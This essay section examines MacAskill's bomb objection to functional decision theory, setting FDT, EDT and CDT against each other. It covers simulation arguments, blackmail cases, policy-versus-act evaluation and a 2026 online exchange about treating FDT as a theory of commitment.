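The story leaves out what the simulation saw, as a commenter on MacAskill's post noticed. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box regardless of how you respond to bombs. The bomb would then be there by mistake, and a follower of FDT would pay the $100 like everyone else. The theories disagree only if the predictor showed the simulation a bomb and based her forecast on how it responded, so we will assume that she did.

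As with the transparent boxes, FDT compares whole policies. Let D be the amount you would pay to avoid burning to death.

| If you learn of a bomb, you take | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left box | It is empty, and you pay nothing | You burn to death | −D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| The right box | The bomb is there, and you pay $100 | The left box is empty, so you take it for free | About −$100 |

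The first policy is better unless D is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. People take much larger risks for much less. For example, driving one mile in the United States carries about a one in a hundred million chance of a death, which is 10¹⁶ times the risk here.

A follower of FDT who reads the note asks what would happen if their decision procedure output "left". The simulation would almost certainly have output "left" too, so there would be no bomb. They don't treat the bomb they have just read about as fixed, for the same reason that they don't treat the million in the transparent box as fixed.

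### The same warning from your future self

Suppose instead that the warning is a letter in your own handwriting, sent from next Tuesday. This changes the problem, because nobody who takes a box with a bomb in it will be alive next Tuesday to write. A genuine letter must come from someone who took the right box, so it is an act report as well as a state report. On a single timeline, people who would respond to the letter by taking the left box never receive it. If the predictor is wrong about one of them, the left box contains the bomb and no letter comes.

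To preserve MacAskill's problem, the letter has to come from a few minutes in the future, when you will have looked into the boxes but not yet taken one. It is then purely a state report, and each theory gives the same recommendation as it did for the note. Advice from this future self would be just as informative, because someone who has looked will recommend the left box if it is empty and the right one if it isn't. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the friend recommends both boxes whatever they see.

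EDT's recommendation depends on how reliable the letter is. MacAskill stipulates that you are certain about the bomb and suggests that near-certainty would do almost as well, but ordinary near-certainty is not enough. Suppose letters like this one wrongly report a bomb once in a billion times. Given that you take the left box, a mistaken letter is then a million billion times as likely as a mistaken predictor, so the chance of a bomb is only about 10⁻¹⁵. Even if you would pay $10 billion to avoid burning to death, the expected cost of that risk is a thousandth of a cent, so a follower of EDT should take the left box too.

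At that price, they should pay the $100 only if false letters are rarer than about one in 10 quadrillion. Probably nobody knows anything that well, including what they can see in an open box. A causal decision theorist's answer depends on what they expect to do, as it did with the armour. Someone who is sure they will take the right box should also be sure that the bomb is there.

So EDT and FDT disagree only if the message is extraordinarily reliable. The rest of the argument assumes that it is.

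### Taking a certain loss

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle called *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If you are certain how the world is and what each option would give you, you should choose the option that gives you the most. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this, because a theory of expected value is needed only when there is uncertainty. You know that the left box will kill you and the right one will cost you $100, so you should take the right one.

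Soares denies that people who reason in this way pass up a certain gain. The hitchhiker who has reached the city seems able to keep the $1,000, but Soares thinks it is a mistake to imagine yourself in the city without paying, because if the driver judged correctly, people who would keep the money are still in the desert. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who also rejects CDT, has replied that you *are* in the city, and that having false beliefs about what would happen if you kept the money seems worse than having strange views about what is rational. Soares accepts this as a fair objection.

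The objection is stronger in MacAskill's case. You can take the left box after reading the letter's true warning without contradiction, because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes and this would be one of them. Soares would consider separately what to do if the predictor was right and what to do if she was wrong, then weight the two answers by how likely each case is. But this favours the left box only if you use the probabilities you had before the letter arrived. If the letter is true and you take the left box, the predictor was certainly wrong.

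### Does it matter that the bomb is so rare?

In comments on a draft of MacAskill's critique, Demski defends using the earlier probabilities. Demski argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into it, and that a policy should be judged by everything that can happen to the people who follow it. People who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there. Demski compares someone who complains about the exception to a gambler who loses a bet that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, then calls the bet irrational.

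MacAskill thinks this standard gives absurd advice in ordinary cases. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but changed your mind after tasting both. You should still choose avocado if you go by your earlier probabilities. Demski answers that the best policy, even by those probabilities, is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like. This is correct because nobody's earlier act depended on which sandwich you would choose.

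The comparison with the gambler is less convincing, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while you can still take the right-hand box. A closer comparison is someone who has lost a bet and could leave without paying. Most people think they should pay, but they owe the winner the money, and nobody will bet with them again if they don't. Neither reason applies in MacAskill's case, because you are the last person in the universe.

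The reply also doesn't cover similar cases in which the terrible act is common. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives one in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes you only if she expects you to cut off your leg thirty years later, painfully and for no further benefit. If waking up adds W to your utility and losing the leg subtracts L, a policy of cutting it off has an expected utility of 0.999 × (W − L), and a policy of keeping it has an expected utility of 0.001 × W. According to FDT, you should cut off your leg unless losing it would be at least about 99.9% as bad as never waking up.

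In this case, nearly everyone with the recommended policy has to carry it out. A defender can't reply that people with the policy are unlikely to end up in this position, and has to argue that cutting off the leg is rational for someone who has already been awake for thirty years. The hitchhiker also has to carry out the recommended policy, but paying $1,000 to someone who saved your life doesn't seem absurd.

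### A good disposition and a good act

Schwarz makes a similar objection using blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on Schwarz's referee report for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain you will never be in such a position again. On FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane" because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

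Schwarz allows that refusing to pay could be a good disposition to have. An engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life might build one that refused. But the agent's own choice would still be a separate question. MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog make the same objection more directly, saying that FDT treats an act as rational because it comes from a disposition that is good to have.

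MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate acts and character separately. The best act and the best character are each the one with the best effects, but a person with the best character will sometimes perform an act that is not the best. Similarly, you win at chess by checkmate, but you play better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing your queen out early, than by thinking only about checkmate. On this view, you can hope to become someone who never gives in to blackmail and still admit that refusing a particular blackmailer is a mistake.

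Defenders of FDT reply that you should follow any rule you would wish you had adopted. Demski thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. If followers of CDT or EDT could choose how to handle future problems of this kind, they would often choose what FDT recommends, whereas a follower of FDT would have no reason to change. Demski takes this as a sign that the other two theories are unstable.

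This is a reason to want an account of rationality on which judgments about acts and policies agree, but it doesn't show that the judgment about the policy has to prevail. A government may want its enemies to believe that it would retaliate against a nuclear attack, and the surest way to convince them may be to actually intend to. If the attack comes anyway, launching the missiles will kill millions of people and save nobody. Acting on the disposition would be terrible even though it was good to have. Someone who agrees about the missiles can't defend taking the left box merely by saying that it was a good policy to have.

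In another of Schwarz's cases, the message you know to be true is that you exist. You are deciding whether to have children, and having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, even though you already exist and nothing you do now can change that.

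A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story can't apply to every generation, since the first ancestor to follow FDT had no FDT-following father to reason about. But the story only has to apply to one father and one child. A child who follows FDT is worse off than one who follows CDT, who exists just as certainly and can choose not to have children.

### Could you be the simulation?

Another defence of taking the left box is that you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the predictor's simulation. Neal used the same possibility to argue for one-boxing. The simulation had to receive the same warning as you. If it takes the left box, nobody burns, and its choice ensures that the real chooser finds no bomb.

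How much this helps depends on what you already expect to do. Suppose you are equally likely to be anyone who reads the warning. If you are the kind of person who takes the right box, both the simulation and the real chooser read it, so there is a 50% chance that you are real. Taking the left box then has a 50% chance of saving someone $100 and a 50% chance of burning you to death, so you should take the right box and pay the $100.

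If you are the kind of person who takes the left box, the real chooser almost always learns that it is empty. Nearly everyone who reads that it holds a bomb is therefore a simulation, so you can take it at almost no risk. People who take the left box and people who don't each have a reason to carry on, and the argument gives neither group a reason to change.

Bentham's Bulldog has two further answers. The first is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you are real because you are conscious. This answer is weak because an accurate simulation would go through the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion. If being conscious affected your choice, the simulation would predict it poorly.

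The second answer is better. A self-interested simulation has no reason to save somebody else $100. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw makes a similar point, that choosing the left box on these grounds requires you to care about your copies as much as yourself, and many people don't. The commenter thinks this may partly explain why human readers find the bomb case convincing.

A letter from your future self also conflicts with the reply that you might be the simulation. The simulation ends as soon as it chooses, so it has no future self who could write to it. If you know the letter is genuine, you therefore know you are not the simulation. The possibility that you are the simulation can give you a reason to doubt the letter, but not a reason to ignore one you know to be true.

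### The exchange of summer 2026

Bentham's Bulldog published the essay on Substack, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 June 2026. Bentham's Bulldog first conceded that one academic decision theorist accepted FDT, Levinstein, who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares, but then corrected this to none because Levinstein doesn't accept the theory.

The essay's main objection is that FDT gives no definite recommendations because, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit, nobody has explained how to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. Schwarz had pointed out that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions by deriving whatever follows from them, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that approach, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. MacAskill adds that the closest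 world in which arithmetic is different might have no atoms, and therefore no boxes.

An obvious repair to FDT is to ask only what you would expect if you learned that your procedure had a certain output. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this turns FDT into a version of EDT that evaluates policies. Learning that your procedure outputs "smoke" would be evidence that you have the lesion, so you would have to choose not to smoke, which is the result FDT's defenders wanted to avoid.

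It is also unclear when two things are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing in different notation if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, but different things if it means the same. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is correct, and therefore no fact about whether the predictor ran your procedure.

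A reply appeared on LessWrong on 3 July. Its writer accepts that FDT is poorly defined and proposes a practical version. You start with the option that CDT recommends and depart from it only if you can find a correspondence between your own decision process and something else in the world, test it and gain from it. The two calculators correspond once you relabel their outputs, and a simulation corresponds to the person it simulates. If the predictor goes only by a gene or by your nationality, there is no such correspondence, so you take both boxes.

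This is an improvement, because it replaces a question about impossible worlds with one that people can investigate. But it makes the right choice depend on the predictor's method. You should take the left box and burn if the dead predictor ran a simulation, but pay $100 if she achieved the same accuracy by looking at your genes.

The Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay includes an argument that this can't be right. Suppose one predictor tests for a gene and another runs a simulation, and they always give the same answer, even when they are wrong. Both send their forecasts to the person who fills the boxes, who uses whichever arrives first. It seems absurd that your choice should depend on which forecast that was. A defender can reply that if the simulation never disagrees with the gene test, it isn't really responding to your reasoning, so you should take both boxes in either case.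 That answers the example, but the defender must then say how much a simulation must be able to disagree with the gene test before it counts as a version of you.

Demski conceded in 2019 that the difficulty about impossible suppositions would seem fatal if other theories could avoid it, but doubts that they can. A follower of EDT who can prove what they are about to do also has to make sense of doing something else. The bomb case can be described as a one-player game, with a chance event and a choice of strategy, in which taking the left box is the best strategy. The table of averages above needs no impossible arithmetic, so even fully solving this difficulty would not settle whether to carry out the strategy once you have read the warning.

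The LessWrong reply compares the predictor to a criminal who encrypts a company's data and demands $100 to restore it. Because the criminal dislikes wasting effort, he attacks only companies that seem likely to pay. A company that refuses to pay will hardly ever be attacked, but once in a trillion trillion cases the criminal misjudges such a company and it loses its data. The writer sees this loss as a normal consequence of a good strategy, and thinks the word "rational" doesn't settle whether we should judge the strategy or the one bad outcome. That is a fair description of the disagreement, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that FDT's critics have made a mistake.

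### If FDT is a theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which Elias Schmied posted on 8 July, tries to end the dispute by treating FDT as a theory of which commitments to make. Schmied adds that you needn't foresee each problem, because you can make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has done this and then reads about the bomb takes the left box out of loyalty to their earlier self. They can admit the act is irrational and wish they had been luckier.

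This helps explain why somebody might take the left box. It doesn't give someone a reason to take that box if they never made the commitment, or if they made it and find they can still take the other one. In a comment on Schmied's post, Wei Dai objects to giving up the word "rational" so easily. Dai would prefer an account on which you should always do what is rational. Until someone shows that no such account is possible, Dai doesn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational.

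Schmied, too, considers the commitment reading incomplete. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied's introduction to the series containing this post, describes it as a starting point. Schmied thinks the full view makes sense only with further claims about metaphysics, which the series goes on to defend.

Timing is also a problem, because MacAskill's predictor is long dead and may have run her simulation before you were born. If so, by CDT's standards you never had a reason to commit to the left box, just as you wouldn't if the forecast were based on your DNA at birth. By EDT's standards, you could commit at any time before the warning arrived. So CDT and EDT still compete over which commitments to make, even if FDT competes with neither over acts.

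To get FDT's answer by causal reasoning, you have to ask what you would have committed to before the forecast, even if you didn't exist then. Carlsmith is sympathetic to acting on policies you would have chosen earlier, but is uneasy about how far back this should go. If you set aside only the warning, you still know who you are and what you care about, but if you go back to before you were born, it isn't clear whose interests the commitment should serve. A commenter on Schmied's post points out that someone who disregarded nearly everything they had learned would have little reason to think their own values were common, and might have to give more weight to other values. If you went back even further, you would be unsure of logic and arithmetic too, and Carlsmith imagines ending up building statues to the average of all logically impossible gods.

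Another commenter on the same post suggested going back only to the moment before you learned which problem you were facing. That is far enough in the bomb case if you judge commitments by EDT, but too late if you judge them by CDT, because the predictor has already made her prediction.
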